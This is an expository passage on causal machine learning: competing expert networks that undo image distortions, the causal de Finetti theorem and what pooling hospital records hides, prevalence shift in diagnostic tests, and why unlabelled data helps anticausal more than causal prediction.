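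The experimenters tested the restored digits with a classifier already trained on ordinary MNIST. It correctly classified 40 per cent of the distorted test digits and about 99 per cent of the originals. Its accuracy on the winning experts' outputs rose from 40 per cent to nearly 99 per cent after about 600 rounds. Its accuracy would also have fallen if an expert had turned 3s into convincing 5s, an error the discriminator could not detect. When the experimenters cut the clean sample from 30,000 digits to 64, all the experts still specialised, and the classifier's accuracy on their outputs was 96 per cent.

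A single network did much worse on the same shuffled images. The experimenters trained three such networks of different widths, and each learned to undo only the contrast inversion. The widest had about 440,000 parameters, against about 270,000 for the ten experts together, so a lack of parameters is not the explanation. The experts had no labels either, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of sharing parameters. The design of the networks may also have put the single one at a disadvantage. With five layers of 3-by-3 filters, each output pixel depends on only an 11-by-11 patch of the input. That is enough for an expert that moves everything 4 pixels to the right, but a network that has to undo all eight shifts must first detect which way the digit has moved, which may not be possible from so small a patch. Layers that enlarged the patch didn't help, but the experimenters don't rule out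 that careful tuning would.

They also varied the number of experts, which in practice nobody would know in advance. With sixteen experts, six won no images and could be discarded, and the restored digits were as easy to classify as before. With only six experts, the classifier's accuracy never exceeded 72 per cent, and most digits were poorly restored.

Finally, they tried the trained experts on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each expert applied the operation it had learned on digits to the letters, regardless of how the letters had been distorted. In causal terms, the distribution of the cause had changed from digits to letters while the mechanisms stayed the same, which is the case where the ICM principle gives the most reason to expect a module to carry over. They also applied three distortions to each letter (noise, a shift up and to the left, and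 inverted contrast) and recovered the original letters by applying the three matching experts in turn. The experimenters chose these experts themselves because they knew the distortions, so the test shows that the learned operations can be combined, but not whether the system could work out the combination. The evidence for both tests is example pictures, with no accuracy figures.

### Whether unrelated tasks explain the specialisation

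Parascandolo and colleagues argue that the experts specialise because the mechanisms are independent. They reason that the tasks contain no information about each other, so an expert that improves on one does not improve on another. This is plausible for noise and contrast inversion, because an expert that gets better at removing noise gains no advantage on inverted digits, and another expert can still win those.

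It fits the shifts less well. Left and down-left shifts, which one expert handled together until about round 750, are overlapping tasks. Moving every digit 4 pixels right restores the left-shifted ones and brings the down-left ones from about 5.7 pixels out of place to 4. Progress on one task is therefore also progress on the other, yet the experts did eventually specialise, probably because no single movement corrects both shifts. Moving everything 4 pixels right and 2 up leaves every digit 2 pixels out of place, and once the discriminator can detect that, an expert that corrects one shift exactly will score higher.

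The committee of six experts supports this reading. One expert handled left, down-left and up-left shifts, which are neighbouring directions. If the tasks were all unrelated, there would be no reason for the same expert to handle these three.

So the conflict between tasks may matter more than their independence, and tasks can conflict without coming from distinct mechanisms. In *Fast and Flexible Image Blind Denoising via Competition of Experts*, Maeda (2019) let networks, called experts, compete to clean photographs that had either random noise or damage from JPEG compression. The strength of the noise varied continuously from 0 to 55, so there were no separate noise mechanisms to discover. The experts still divided up the range, and did so more finely when there were more of them. With seven experts, average image quality was about 1 decibel higher than with a single network of the same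 design. Maeda attributes the division to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to get worse at old tasks while it trains on new ones. Specialisation among competing experts is therefore not by itself evidence that independent mechanisms produced the data.

Unrelated mechanisms do not guarantee specialisation either. The ten runs that started from random weights failed, although they used the same distortions as the successful runs. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proves for an idealised model of two experts that an arbitrarily small early lead can grow until one expert receives all the data, because an expert with more data learns faster and so receives even more. Maeda observed the same failure when he started the competition without pretraining, and avoided it by training one network until it stopped improving and then copying its weights to all the others.

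Identity pretraining works similarly. Both methods divide the work more cleanly by making the experts more alike at the start, whereas experts trained separately do better without a common starting point.

### What later versions divide the data by

*Competitive Training of Mixtures of Independent Deep Generative Models* (Locatello, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to networks that generate images. Each generator trains on its own portion of the data. Then a discriminator for each generator estimates how likely that generator is to produce each training image, and each image goes to the generator with the highest estimate. The paper shows that k-means, a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving the centres, is a special case of this procedure.

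They admit that independence is a restrictive assumption for images, because all the mechanisms share low-level features. Training a generator on one image therefore improves it on all images, and a generator that starts out better could win every image. To prevent this, they first train all the generators on random portions of the data, and let any generator that wins too few images keep training on the ones it handles best.

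On artificial data with three or five clusters, each generator covered exactly one. With nine, some generators still covered several. On MNIST, 15 generators sorted the digits partly by shape and partly by style, such as tilted or bold. On photographs of celebrities, five generators sorted largely by hair and background colour. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the 15 small generators scored 10.0 on MNIST, compared with 18.0 for one small generator and 9.4 for one large one. When a single generator was already good, competition added little or nothing. Photographs with similar hair and backgrounds form a useful cluster, but there is no particular reason to think that one mechanism produced them and a different one produced the rest.

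The grouping depends on how the competition is scored. Von Kügelgen, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues (2020) found this in *Towards causal generative scene models via competition of experts*, using simple scenes of overlapping circles, squares and triangles. Their experts compete for parts of a scene, working from front to back, and only the winner trains on the part it has explained. When every shape had its own colour, a score that combined appearance and shape led to one expert per kind of object. When the colours were random, the same score failed because an expert that started slightly better at red kept winning red regions, trained on them and became the expert for red. The researchers then scored only how well each expert reproduced a region's outline, and picked the winner at random, with better experts more likely to win. After these changes, most experts specialised in one shape, whatever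 its colour.

The scenes contained both regularities throughout, and the experimenters decided which one the experts should find. They acknowledge that the choice of score depends on the data and may draw on prior knowledge. In a later paper, *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate*, Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues (2021), a team that includes four of the same researchers, use motion to make the division instead. They first separate objects in videos by grouping parts that move together, then train generative models.

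### Smaller shifts and orthogonal experts

In *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023) made the original problem harder by reducing the shifts. Plain competition still led to one expert per direction with shifts of 5 pixels, but never with shifts of 2 pixels, even over many more rounds.

They then tested whether small shifts are harder to undo or only harder to tell apart. They replaced the discriminator with an oracle that knew which distortion each image had undergone, which amounts to restoring the labels. With the oracle, a classifier recognised between 96.9 and 97.2 per cent of the restored digits for every shift from 1 to 5 pixels. The experts could therefore undo small shifts once they received the right images. Plain competition failed because the labels were missing. When several experts' outputs look almost equally good, the discriminator's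 choice of winner is unreliable, and experts train on the wrong images.

Their main remedy is to force the experts' internal outputs apart. After the fourth layer of each network, the first expert's output stays as it is. The second loses whatever component it has in common with the first, the third loses what it has in common with either, and so on. In symbols, if u_k is the output of expert k at that layer, the network replaces it with

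v_k = u_k − Σ_{i<k} [(v_i, u_k)/(v_i, v_i)] v_i

where (a, b) is the inner product of two vectors, so that all the v_k are at right angles to one another. A second device helps experts that have won nothing. It takes the least convincing 30 per cent of images from an expert that seems to have claimed several distortions, and gives them to an idle one.

With the orthogonal layer, experts specialised even on 2-pixel shifts. With both devices and the usual 4-pixel shifts, they settled about 3.5 times as fast as under plain competition. This speed comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original method. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk stopped these runs after 200 rounds, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues allowed 2,000. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk's printed algorithm also has no identity pretraining, and if their plain version lacked it too, a poor start may explain some of its slowness.

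The orthogonal layer also makes the experts depend on one another by design. Computing expert 10's output requires running the other nine up to the fourth layer, so removing or retraining expert 1 would affect the rest. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk acknowledge that their experts exchange information, and argue that a system that updates its model of a shift to the right should perhaps update its model of a shift to the left as well. That is reasonable for related mechanisms, but it gives up the independence that separate training would have provided. The extra layer compensates for missing labels. When the oracle supplied them, adding the layer slightly lowered accuracy, to between 96.3 and 97.0 per cent.

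None of these methods sorts images that several mechanisms have affected at once. Parascandolo and colleagues call this a natural extension and give lighting and position in a portrait as an example. Each image would then need more than one label. *DIVIDE* (Chawla, Slautin and colleagues, 2025) treats a related problem in materials science, where one measured number reflects several physical effects. It avoids competition by giving each mechanism its own input. In the simplest test, a colour patch and a position each contribute to a sum. A neural network processes the patch, and the coordinates enter the model directly. The model predicts the sum well, but this does not determine the two effects, because adding any constant to the effect of colour and subtracting it from the effect of position leaves the sum unchanged. To fix the constant, the researchers need to know the true value of one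 effect at some point, so they assume that position contributes nothing at (0, 0). In general, the method needs one fewer such constraint than there are mechanisms.

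## Records from many hospitals: what merging environments hides

In the image experiments, each image came from one distortion, so a label could identify the mechanism behind it. Each hospital record, however, depends on two mechanisms. Suppose we have two yes/no facts about every patient: whether the patient has a certain symptom, X, and whether the doctor makes a certain diagnosis, Y. (Y is the doctor's conclusion, not the disease itself, so X causes Y.) The local population determines how common the symptom is, P(X), and the doctors' habits determine P(Y|X). Both vary from hospital to hospital. A label can identify only the hospital, which is the environment here, and pooling the records discards that label.

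### Exchangeable records

Observations are exchangeable if every reordering of the sequence has the same probability. All i.i.d. sequences are exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, illustrate this with two urns, but the coins from the previous sections can illustrate it too. Someone picks either a 0.8 coin or a 0.2 coin at random and tosses it repeatedly without telling us which it is. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.16 with either coin, and so does a tail followed by a head. But the tosses are not independent, because each one is evidence about which coin was picked, and so about the other tosses.

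Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no observations has this form. A hidden parameter θ takes one random value for the whole sequence, and given θ the observations are i.i.d.:

P(x_1, …, x_N) = ∫ p(x_1|θ) × … × p(x_N|θ) dμ(θ)

Here μ is the distribution of θ. In the example, θ is the coin's chance of heads and μ gives 0.8 and 0.2 equal weight. If μ puts all its weight on one value, the sequence is i.i.d.

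Applying the theorem to the patients of one hospital, with a pair (X_n, Y_n) for each patient, gives a single parameter for the joint distribution of symptoms and diagnoses. The theorem does not split this parameter into a part for the population and a part for the doctors.

### The causal de Finetti theorem

In *Causal de Finetti* (2023), Guo, Tóth and colleagues add a condition that produces the split. For every n,

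Y_1, …, Y_n are independent of X_(n+1), given X_1, …, X_n

They prove that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no pairs satisfies this condition if and only if there are two statistically independent parameters, θ and ψ, such that

P(x_1, y_1, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏_n p(y_n|x_n, ψ) p(x_n|θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

The parameter θ is the probability that a patient has the symptom. The parameter ψ contains two probabilities of the diagnosis, one for patients with the symptom and one for patients without it.

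Suppose we want to predict some patients' diagnoses and already know their symptoms. According to the condition, learning one more patient's symptom doesn't help. We would learn something about how common the symptom is at this hospital, but nothing about how the doctors there make diagnoses. Learning both that patient's symptom and diagnosis would help, because we would then learn something about the doctors.

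The theorem gives the ICM principle a statistical form. Mechanisms do not influence each other if somebody could change θ and ψ separately, and they do not inform each other if θ and ψ are statistically independent. Guo and colleagues present this as replacing a metaphysical belief about mechanisms with an assumption about observable records. The theorem does not prove that any real hospital's θ and ψ are unrelated, but records from many hospitals could contradict that assumption, whereas nobody can compute algorithmic mutual information. The theorem also extends to variables with more than two categories and to more variables, with one independent parameter for each mechanism. The researchers only conjecture that it holds for continuous variables.

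### Why groups reveal the direction

Suppose there are four equally common types of hospital. The symptom is either frequent (probability 0.9) or rare (0.1), and the doctors make the diagnosis either readily (probability 0.8 with the symptom and 0.6 without) or cautiously (0.4 and 0.2). The last three columns follow from the first three.

| Symptom rate | Diagnosis rate with symptom | Diagnosis rate without symptom | Overall diagnosis rate | Symptom rate among diagnosed | Symptom rate among undiagnosed |
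|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The first three columns describe the causal factorisation P(X)P(Y|X), and the last three describe P(Y)P(X|Y). In the causal factorisation, a hospital's symptom rate carries no information about its doctors, whereas in the other, the overall diagnosis rate completely determines the remaining two columns.

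Two patients from each hospital are enough, in principle, to detect this difference. If the first patient has the symptom, the chance that this patient also has the diagnosis is 0.6, whether or not the second patient has the symptom. If diagnoses caused symptoms, the chance that a first patient with the diagnosis has the symptom would likewise not depend on whether the second patient has the diagnosis. But that chance is 0.64 when the second patient has the diagnosis and 0.54 when the second patient does not.

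A graph shows where the asymmetry comes from. For two patients at one hospital, θ has arrows to X_1 and X_2, ψ has arrows to Y_1 and Y_2, and each patient's X has an arrow to that patient's Y. Two paths connect X_1 with Y_2:

X_1 ← θ → X_2 → Y_2

X_1 → Y_1 ← ψ → Y_2

Knowing X_2 blocks the first path, and the second stays blocked as long as we don't know Y_1, where two arrows meet. If we know Y_1 but not X_2, both paths are open.

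Records from a single hospital cannot show any of this, however many patients it has. Its θ and ψ never change, so its records look i.i.d., and an i.i.d. sample of two variables fits X → Y and Y → X equally well unless one assumes more about the mechanism. Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that an exchangeable sequence contains only one value of each of its variables, which is too few to test a condition about their dependence. Each additional hospital is another run of the same process and so provides another value of each variable.

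With more than two variables, i.i.d. data narrow the causal graph down only to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Guo and colleagues prove that data from many environments identify a single graph if every variable's distribution varies between environments and the data contain no independences except those that follow from the graph (faithfulness). For two variables, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) weaken the first condition in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*. Still assuming faithfulness, they prove that the causal direction is identifiable even if only P(X) or only P(Y|X) varies. This fits the graph, since θ and ψ each create a separate path. If neither varies, all hospitals have the same distribution and their records are i.i.d. again.

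Guo and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. In the two-variable experiment, the noise distribution and the strength of the causal effect varied between environments, and some environments had an extra nonlinear term. The method received only two observations from each environment. It ran three independence tests, one for each structure (X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither), and chose the structure whose test had the highest p-value. Over 100 repetitions, its accuracy approached 100 per cent as the number of environments grew, and it outperformed six established methods. It also did best at recovering random graphs of three yes/no variables.

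Five of the six competitors assume i.i.d. data, so the comparison mostly confirms that such methods are poorly suited to many small environments. The sixth, CD-NOD, is meant for changing distributions, but each environment supplied only two observations, which presumably gave it little to learn from. The artificial data also satisfied the new method's assumptions by construction, so the method's success is little evidence of how it would perform on data from real hospitals.

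### What the pooled records still contain

Now suppose we merge the records of many equally large hospitals and shuffle them. If θ and ψ vary independently, the distribution of a single pooled record is

P(x, y) = ∫∫ p(y|x, ψ) p(x|θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ) = [∫ p(x|θ) dμ(θ)] × [∫ p(y|x, ψ) dν(ψ)]

The double integral splits into a product of two integrals because no factor contains both parameters. The first bracket is the pooled P(x), so the second, which averages the hospitals' mechanisms, must be the pooled P(y|x). For the four types of hospital, this average gives a diagnosis rate of 0.6 with the symptom and 0.4 without it, and the difference of 0.2 is the same as in each hospital.

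*Do Finetti* (Guo et al.) shows that the average also equals P(Y|do(X=x)), the distribution Y would have if somebody set X to x. Pooling therefore does no harm if we want the effect on a patient at a randomly chosen hospital.

Merging the records conceals how much the hospitals differ. In the example, 60 per cent of all patients with the symptom receive the diagnosis, but the rate is 80 per cent in half the hospitals and 40 per cent in the rest. If we know which patients come from the same hospital, even one record helps predict the next diagnosis there. Suppose a patient with the symptom receives the diagnosis. The doctors at that hospital are then twice as likely to be the ready kind as the cautious kind, and the chance of a diagnosis for their next patient with the symptom rises from 60 to 67 per cent. *Do Finetti* makes the same point about interventions. Other observations from an environment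 can improve a prediction of an intervention's effect there, which cannot happen with i.i.d. data.

Shuffling the pooled records removes all evidence of causal direction. In the pooled records, 30 per cent of patients have both the symptom and the diagnosis, 30 per cent have neither, 20 per cent have only the symptom and 20 per cent only the diagnosis. Swapping symptom and diagnosis leaves these figures unchanged. The evidence was in pairs of patients from the same hospital, and after shuffling nobody can tell which patients shared a hospital. Collecting more patients would make the four percentages more precise but would not recover the causal direction.

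### Two hospitals and a false effect

The pooled effect was correct only because θ and ψ varied independently. Suppose instead that we have two hospitals with the same number of patients. In hospital A, 90 per cent of patients have the symptom, and the diagnosis rate is 0.8 with the symptom and 0.6 without it. In hospital B, 10 per cent have the symptom, and the rates are 0.4 and 0.2. In both hospitals, the symptom raises the chance of a diagnosis by 0.2.

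In the pooled records, nine out of ten patients with the symptom come from A, so their diagnosis rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Nine out of ten patients without it come from B, so their rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The symptom therefore appears to raise the diagnosis rate by 0.52, when its true effect is 0.2. The extra 0.32 arises because patients with the symptom are mostly at the hospital where doctors make the diagnosis more readily.

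In general, with equally large hospitals, the pooled diagnosis rate for patients with the symptom is

mean(ψ_1) + Cov(θ, ψ_1) / mean(θ)

where ψ_1 is a hospital's diagnosis rate for patients with the symptom, and the covariance measures how far θ and ψ_1 rise and fall together across hospitals. Here the covariance is 0.08 and the formula gives 0.6 + 0.08/0.5 = 0.76. With zero covariance, only the average mechanism remains.

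The distortion can also reverse the sign of the effect. If the two hospitals swapped doctors, so that A had the more cautious ones, the pooled diagnosis rate would be 0.44 with the symptom and 0.56 without. The symptom would seem to make a diagnosis less likely, although it makes one more likely in both hospitals. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pooled effect can be wrong even if the two mechanisms have no real connection. If we drew two hospitals at random from the four types, they would differ in both respects a quarter of the time, and the pooled effect would then be too high or too low by 0.32. The typical error shrinks as we add randomly drawn hospitals, to about 0.03 with 100 of them. But if hospitals where the symptom is common tend to have readier doctors, perhaps because they are specialist centres, the error will not shrink however many we add. In all these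 cases, anyone who has kept the hospital labels can compute the effect within each hospital and average the results, which gives 0.2.

### Looking for changes that are independent or few

With many patients from each hospital, we can estimate the mechanisms, as in the table, and look for the direction in which they vary independently. Guo and colleagues describe CD-NOD (Huang and colleagues, 2020) as taking this approach. It represents each environment's distributions by kernel mean embeddings, which turn each distribution into a single point in a mathematical space, and tests whether the mechanisms change independently.

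Another approach is the Mechanism Shift Score of Perry and colleagues (2022). According to Reizinger and colleagues, it is the number of conditional distributions that differ between environments, and the true graph has the lowest score. The four types of hospital form six pairs. In the causal direction, four pairs differ in one mechanism and two differ in both, for a total of 8 changes. In the reverse direction, both factors differ in every pair, for a total of 12.

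This count depends on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as well as on independence. If every hospital had its own symptom rate and its own diagnostic habits, both factors would change between every pair of hospitals whichever causal direction we assumed, and the two directions would score equally. A test of whether the factors vary independently could still find the causal direction.

### How many environments, and which assumptions

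The number of environments matters when samples are small. With two patients from each of the four types of hospital, distinguishing 0.64 from 0.54 would take several hundred hospitals, more than most studies have.

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that three environments can be enough, for any number of variables. They assume that the observed variables are the same function f of independent noise terms in every environment, and that only the noise distributions change. For X_1 → X_2, this means X_1 = S_1 and X_2 = f_2(X_1, S_2), where S_1 and S_2 are the noise terms.

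The proof compares the logarithm of the data's density in a base environment, numbered 0, with that in another environment e. Each logarithm is the log density of the noise plus a term for how much f stretches or compresses the space. This second term is the same in both environments, so it cancels when we subtract. The slope of the difference in the direction of X_2 is then

(∂s_2/∂x_2) × d/ds_2 [log p^0(s_2) − log p^e(s_2)]

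The first factor depends only on f. If we divide the slope for environment 1 by the slope for environment 2, this factor cancels as well, and the ratio depends on S_2 alone. Since S_2 is independent of X_1, so is the ratio. The corresponding ratio for X_1 contains both noise terms and depends on X_2. The effect is therefore the variable whose ratio is independent of the other variable. With more variables, the procedure finds a variable that has no effects, removes it, and repeats.

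Montagna and Locatello tried this on artificial data with 3,000 observations from each of three environments. The inferred causal order ruled out about 10% of the true edges with three variables and about 30% with twenty. Four methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. They describe their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and leave practical methods for real data to later work.

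Using so few environments requires stronger assumptions. The function f must be smooth and invertible, which rules out yes/no variables such as those in the hospital records. The distribution of every noise term must change between environments, while f must stay the same. The doctors at every hospital would therefore have to apply the same rule and could differ only in how the unrecorded influences on their decisions are distributed. The causal de Finetti theorem allows the rule itself to differ between hospitals.

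All these methods also need a record of which patients share a hospital, though not the hospital's name. If that record is lost, sorting the patients by hospital again is much harder than sorting the distorted images was, because two yes/no facts about a patient contain very little information about the hospital.

Many datasets come as one long list without groups. The Tübingen collection, the standard real-world benchmark for telling cause from effect, contains 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, from 37 fields. Brogueira and Figueiredo judge that 74.4 per cent of its datasets are better described as exchangeable than as i.i.d., because they involve hidden influences whose distribution nobody knows. Being exchangeable doesn't make the causal de Finetti condition testable within any one of these datasets.

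Brogueira and Figueiredo generated many artificial cause–effect datasets, each with its own randomly chosen mechanism and hidden influences, and trained a neural network on them to tell cause from effect. The network performed about as well on the Tübingen pairs as the leading methods. They take this as strong evidence that their way of generating data is realistic, but the evidence is somewhat weaker because they had designed the artificial data to match statistics of the Tübingen pairs.

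Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Suppose age, which the records omit, affects both the symptom and the doctors' readiness to make the diagnosis. A hospital with older patients will then differ from others in both θ and ψ, so the two are no longer independent. Selection can cause a similar problem, which is why Montagna and Locatello exclude it too. Hospital records include only people who came to a hospital, and they may have come because of the symptom.

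Suppose half of all hospitals are like A and half are like B. For a patient with the symptom, the chance of a diagnosis is 0.80 if another patient at the same hospital has the symptom and 0.60 if not, so the condition fails in the true causal direction. It also fails in the reverse direction, with corresponding figures of 0.87 and 0.55. With enough hospitals, an analyst who looked at the test results would reject both directions and suspect a common cause, but the rule of choosing the structure with the highest p-value would still select one.

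## A medical test in a new population: what must be relearned when one mechanism changes

Suppose we already know the causal direction and want a model from one population to work in another. A disease causes a test result. The test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 95 per cent of people who don't (its specificity). The two mechanisms are P(disease), which is the prevalence, and P(test|disease), which consists of the sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who receives a positive result wants to know a different probability, P(disease|positive).

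In the first population, 1 per cent of people have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. About 15 per cent of the 585 positive results are therefore correct. In the second population, 10 per cent of people have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 900 ill people and 450 healthy people test positive, so about 67 per cent of the positive results are correct, although the test is the same.

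| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 10% |
| Positive rate among the ill | 90% | 90% |
| Positive rate among the healthy | 5% | 5% |
| Overall positive rate | 5.85% | 13.5% |
| Share ill among those who test positive | 15.4% | 66.7% |
| Share ill among those who test negative | 0.11% | 1.16% |

The first three rows are the causal factorisation, where one number changes. The last three are the reverse factorisation, where all of them do.

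### Replacing one factor

A model that learned P(disease|test) directly from the first population would still give a 15 per cent probability of disease for every positive result in the second. A model that stores the two mechanisms separately needs only the new prevalence, and Bayes' rule then gives the correct 67 per cent. A positive result is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely from an ill person as from a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99 (15 per cent) in the first population, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1 (67 per cent) in the second.

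We can even correct the direct model without decomposing it. The odds of disease before the test are 11 times as high in the second population, so multiplying the model's odds by 11 corrects its answer for both positive and negative results. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers a range of medical image classifiers, lists this kind of recalibration among the steps where prevalence matters most. It also warns that several common performance scores depend on prevalence. One is F1, the harmonic mean of the sensitivity and the share of positive results that are correct. For our test, F1 would rise from 0.26 to 0.77 even though the test is no better. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), common methods of developing medical models still don't account for such shifts well enough.

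The repair works only if P(test|disease) is the same in both populations. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, but grants that features of a population can make them vary with prevalence. A specialist clinic may see both more cases and more advanced ones, which are easier to detect. The test's sensitivity would then be higher there because "disease" includes both mild and severe cases, and more of the clinic's cases are severe. Adding severity to the causal graph might restore a fixed mechanism.

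Some tests come close to the ideal. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile* is a meta-analysis of a test for a gut infection. In studies where fewer than 15 per cent of samples were infected, sensitivity averaged 0.99 and specificity 0.96. In studies with more infected samples, the averages were 0.97 and 0.95. But results varied considerably between the studies in each group, so the test may still perform differently in any two hospitals.

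### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The doctor is predicting a cause from its effect. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call this anticausal prediction and argue that it is very common in machine learning. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, for example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. Causal prediction goes from cause to effect, as in their example of predicting how a cell will splice a stretch of genetic sequence. The basic splicing machinery may be much the same across species even though the sequences differ.

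They write X for the input of a prediction and Y for the output, whichever of the two is the cause, and ask what one can do with various kinds of additional data:

| Additional data | Predicting an effect from its cause | Predicting a cause from its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from a new distribution | Keep the old prediction (covariate shift) | Find out which mechanism changed, then rebuild the prediction |
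| Outputs from a new distribution | Find out which mechanism changed, then rebuild the prediction | Put the new P(Y) into Bayes' rule (prior shift) |
| Input–output pairs after the function changed | Relearn the function and keep the old noise | Do the same, then apply Bayes' rule |
| More inputs from the old distribution | No help | Possible help |

Covariate shift and prior shift are the easy cases, and in both the distribution of the cause changes. In covariate shift the cause is the input X, and a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), so we can keep the same prediction rule. In prior shift, as in the medical example, the cause is the output Y, and we replace the old P(Y) with the new one.

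Identifying what changed is harder if we observe a change only in the effect. Suppose we have test results from the second population but no diagnoses, and 13.5 per cent are positive. If the test still works as before, the positive rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × prevalence, so the prevalence must be 10 per cent and a positive result means a 67 per cent chance of disease. This calculation would fail only for a test that was positive equally often among the ill and the healthy, because its positive rate would not depend on prevalence. But perhaps the prevalence is still 1 per cent and a bad batch of tests has lowered the specificity to 87.3 per cent. The positive rate would again be 13.5 per cent, but a positive result would mean only a 6.7 per cent chance of disease.

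We can't tell from the ICM principle which of these happened. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch what they call rough ideas for deciding, which apply when the effect is a number equal to a function of the cause plus independent noise. The effect's distribution then combines the distribution of the function's values with that of the noise. If, say, the noise is a bell curve and the distribution of the function's values contains no bell curve, one can separate the two and check which has changed. A positive rate is a single number, so it can't be separated this way.

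When the mechanism has changed, one needs new pairs of causes and effects, though some of the old knowledge may still be usable. If only the function has changed, Schölkopf and colleagues relearn it from the new pairs and take the distributions of the cause and the noise from the old data. If the function is the same but the noise differs, they fit one function to both datasets and allow each its own noise.

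### What unlabelled data can add

In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few examples with known outputs and many inputs without them. The extra inputs improve our knowledge of P(X), so they help prediction only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X). In causal prediction, P(X) and P(Y|X) are independent mechanisms, so Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that the extra inputs are useless. They may be valuable when the prediction is anticausal.

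A register of 10,000 people that records who is ill, but not their test results, gives a good estimate of the prevalence but no information about the test's sensitivity. A list of 10,000 test results without diagnoses gives a good estimate of the overall positive rate. If a small labelled study has already established the sensitivity and specificity, we can work out the prevalence from the positive rate, and then P(disease|positive).

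Semi-supervised methods usually assume some such link, commonly that inputs in the same cluster have the same output. If a disease causes high levels of a substance in the blood and healthy people have low levels, the unlabelled measurements form two clusters, and a few diagnoses are enough to show which cluster is which. In the causal direction there is no comparable reason for the assumption to hold. A town may have many students and many pensioners, but this doesn't imply that the risk of a disease jumps somewhere between their ages.

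Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, prove a version of this argument for a simple model where Y is an increasing function of X with no noise. Unlabelled inputs help fill in the function between known points if and only if P(X) and the function violate a mathematical independence condition. Janzing and Schölkopf expect this violation only in the anticausal direction.

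Doctors normally use both causes and effects of a disease, such as smoking and a test result. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue that the useful information is then in the distribution of the effect features given the cause features. Suppose unlabelled records show positive rates of 13.5 per cent among smokers and 5.85 per cent among non-smokers. If the test works equally well in both groups, 10 per cent of the smokers and 1 per cent of the non-smokers are ill. This calculation does not depend on how many people smoke, although a standard semi-supervised method would use that information as part of the input distribution.

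To check their prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' published results. They sorted the datasets by causal direction, counting a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it. In a benchmark of eight datasets and eleven semi-supervised methods, unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the only causal one. They then examined results for self-training, where a model adds its own predictions on unlabelled data to its training set, on 26 datasets. Self-training reduced errors on several anticausal or confounded datasets but not significantly on the three causal ones.

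The third comparison, of 31 datasets with numerical targets, gives the clearest figures. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but did not significantly reduce it on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can produce, so it adds nothing to the fact that all seven improved. Schölkopf and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the two groups differ. They describe their sorting for the first two comparisons as subjective, but they sorted the numerical datasets before analysing the results. The evidence agrees with the prediction, but there were only four causal datasets in the first two comparisons and nine in the third, which is hardly enough to rule out a modest benefit in the causal direction.

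### A larger test on language

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, did the same for language tasks, where the way people produced the data often determines the causal direction. An article exists before its summary, so summarising is causal prediction. A reviewer's opinion comes before the review, so inferring the opinion from the text is anticausal. Translation can be either, depending on which sentence is the original. Developers of translation systems commonly pool both kinds of sentence pairs without recording which language was the original, and Jin and colleagues recommend recording it.

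In the published results they collected, semi-supervised learning improved scores by an average of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points on 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The standard deviation among the causal tasks was 4.23, so individual results were often far from the average. If unlabelled inputs contain no information about the mechanism, an ideal learner would ignore them and every improvement would be close to zero. Real algorithms do use them, which can make a model worse. The p-value assumes that the results are independent, though some of them presumably used the same methods or datasets.

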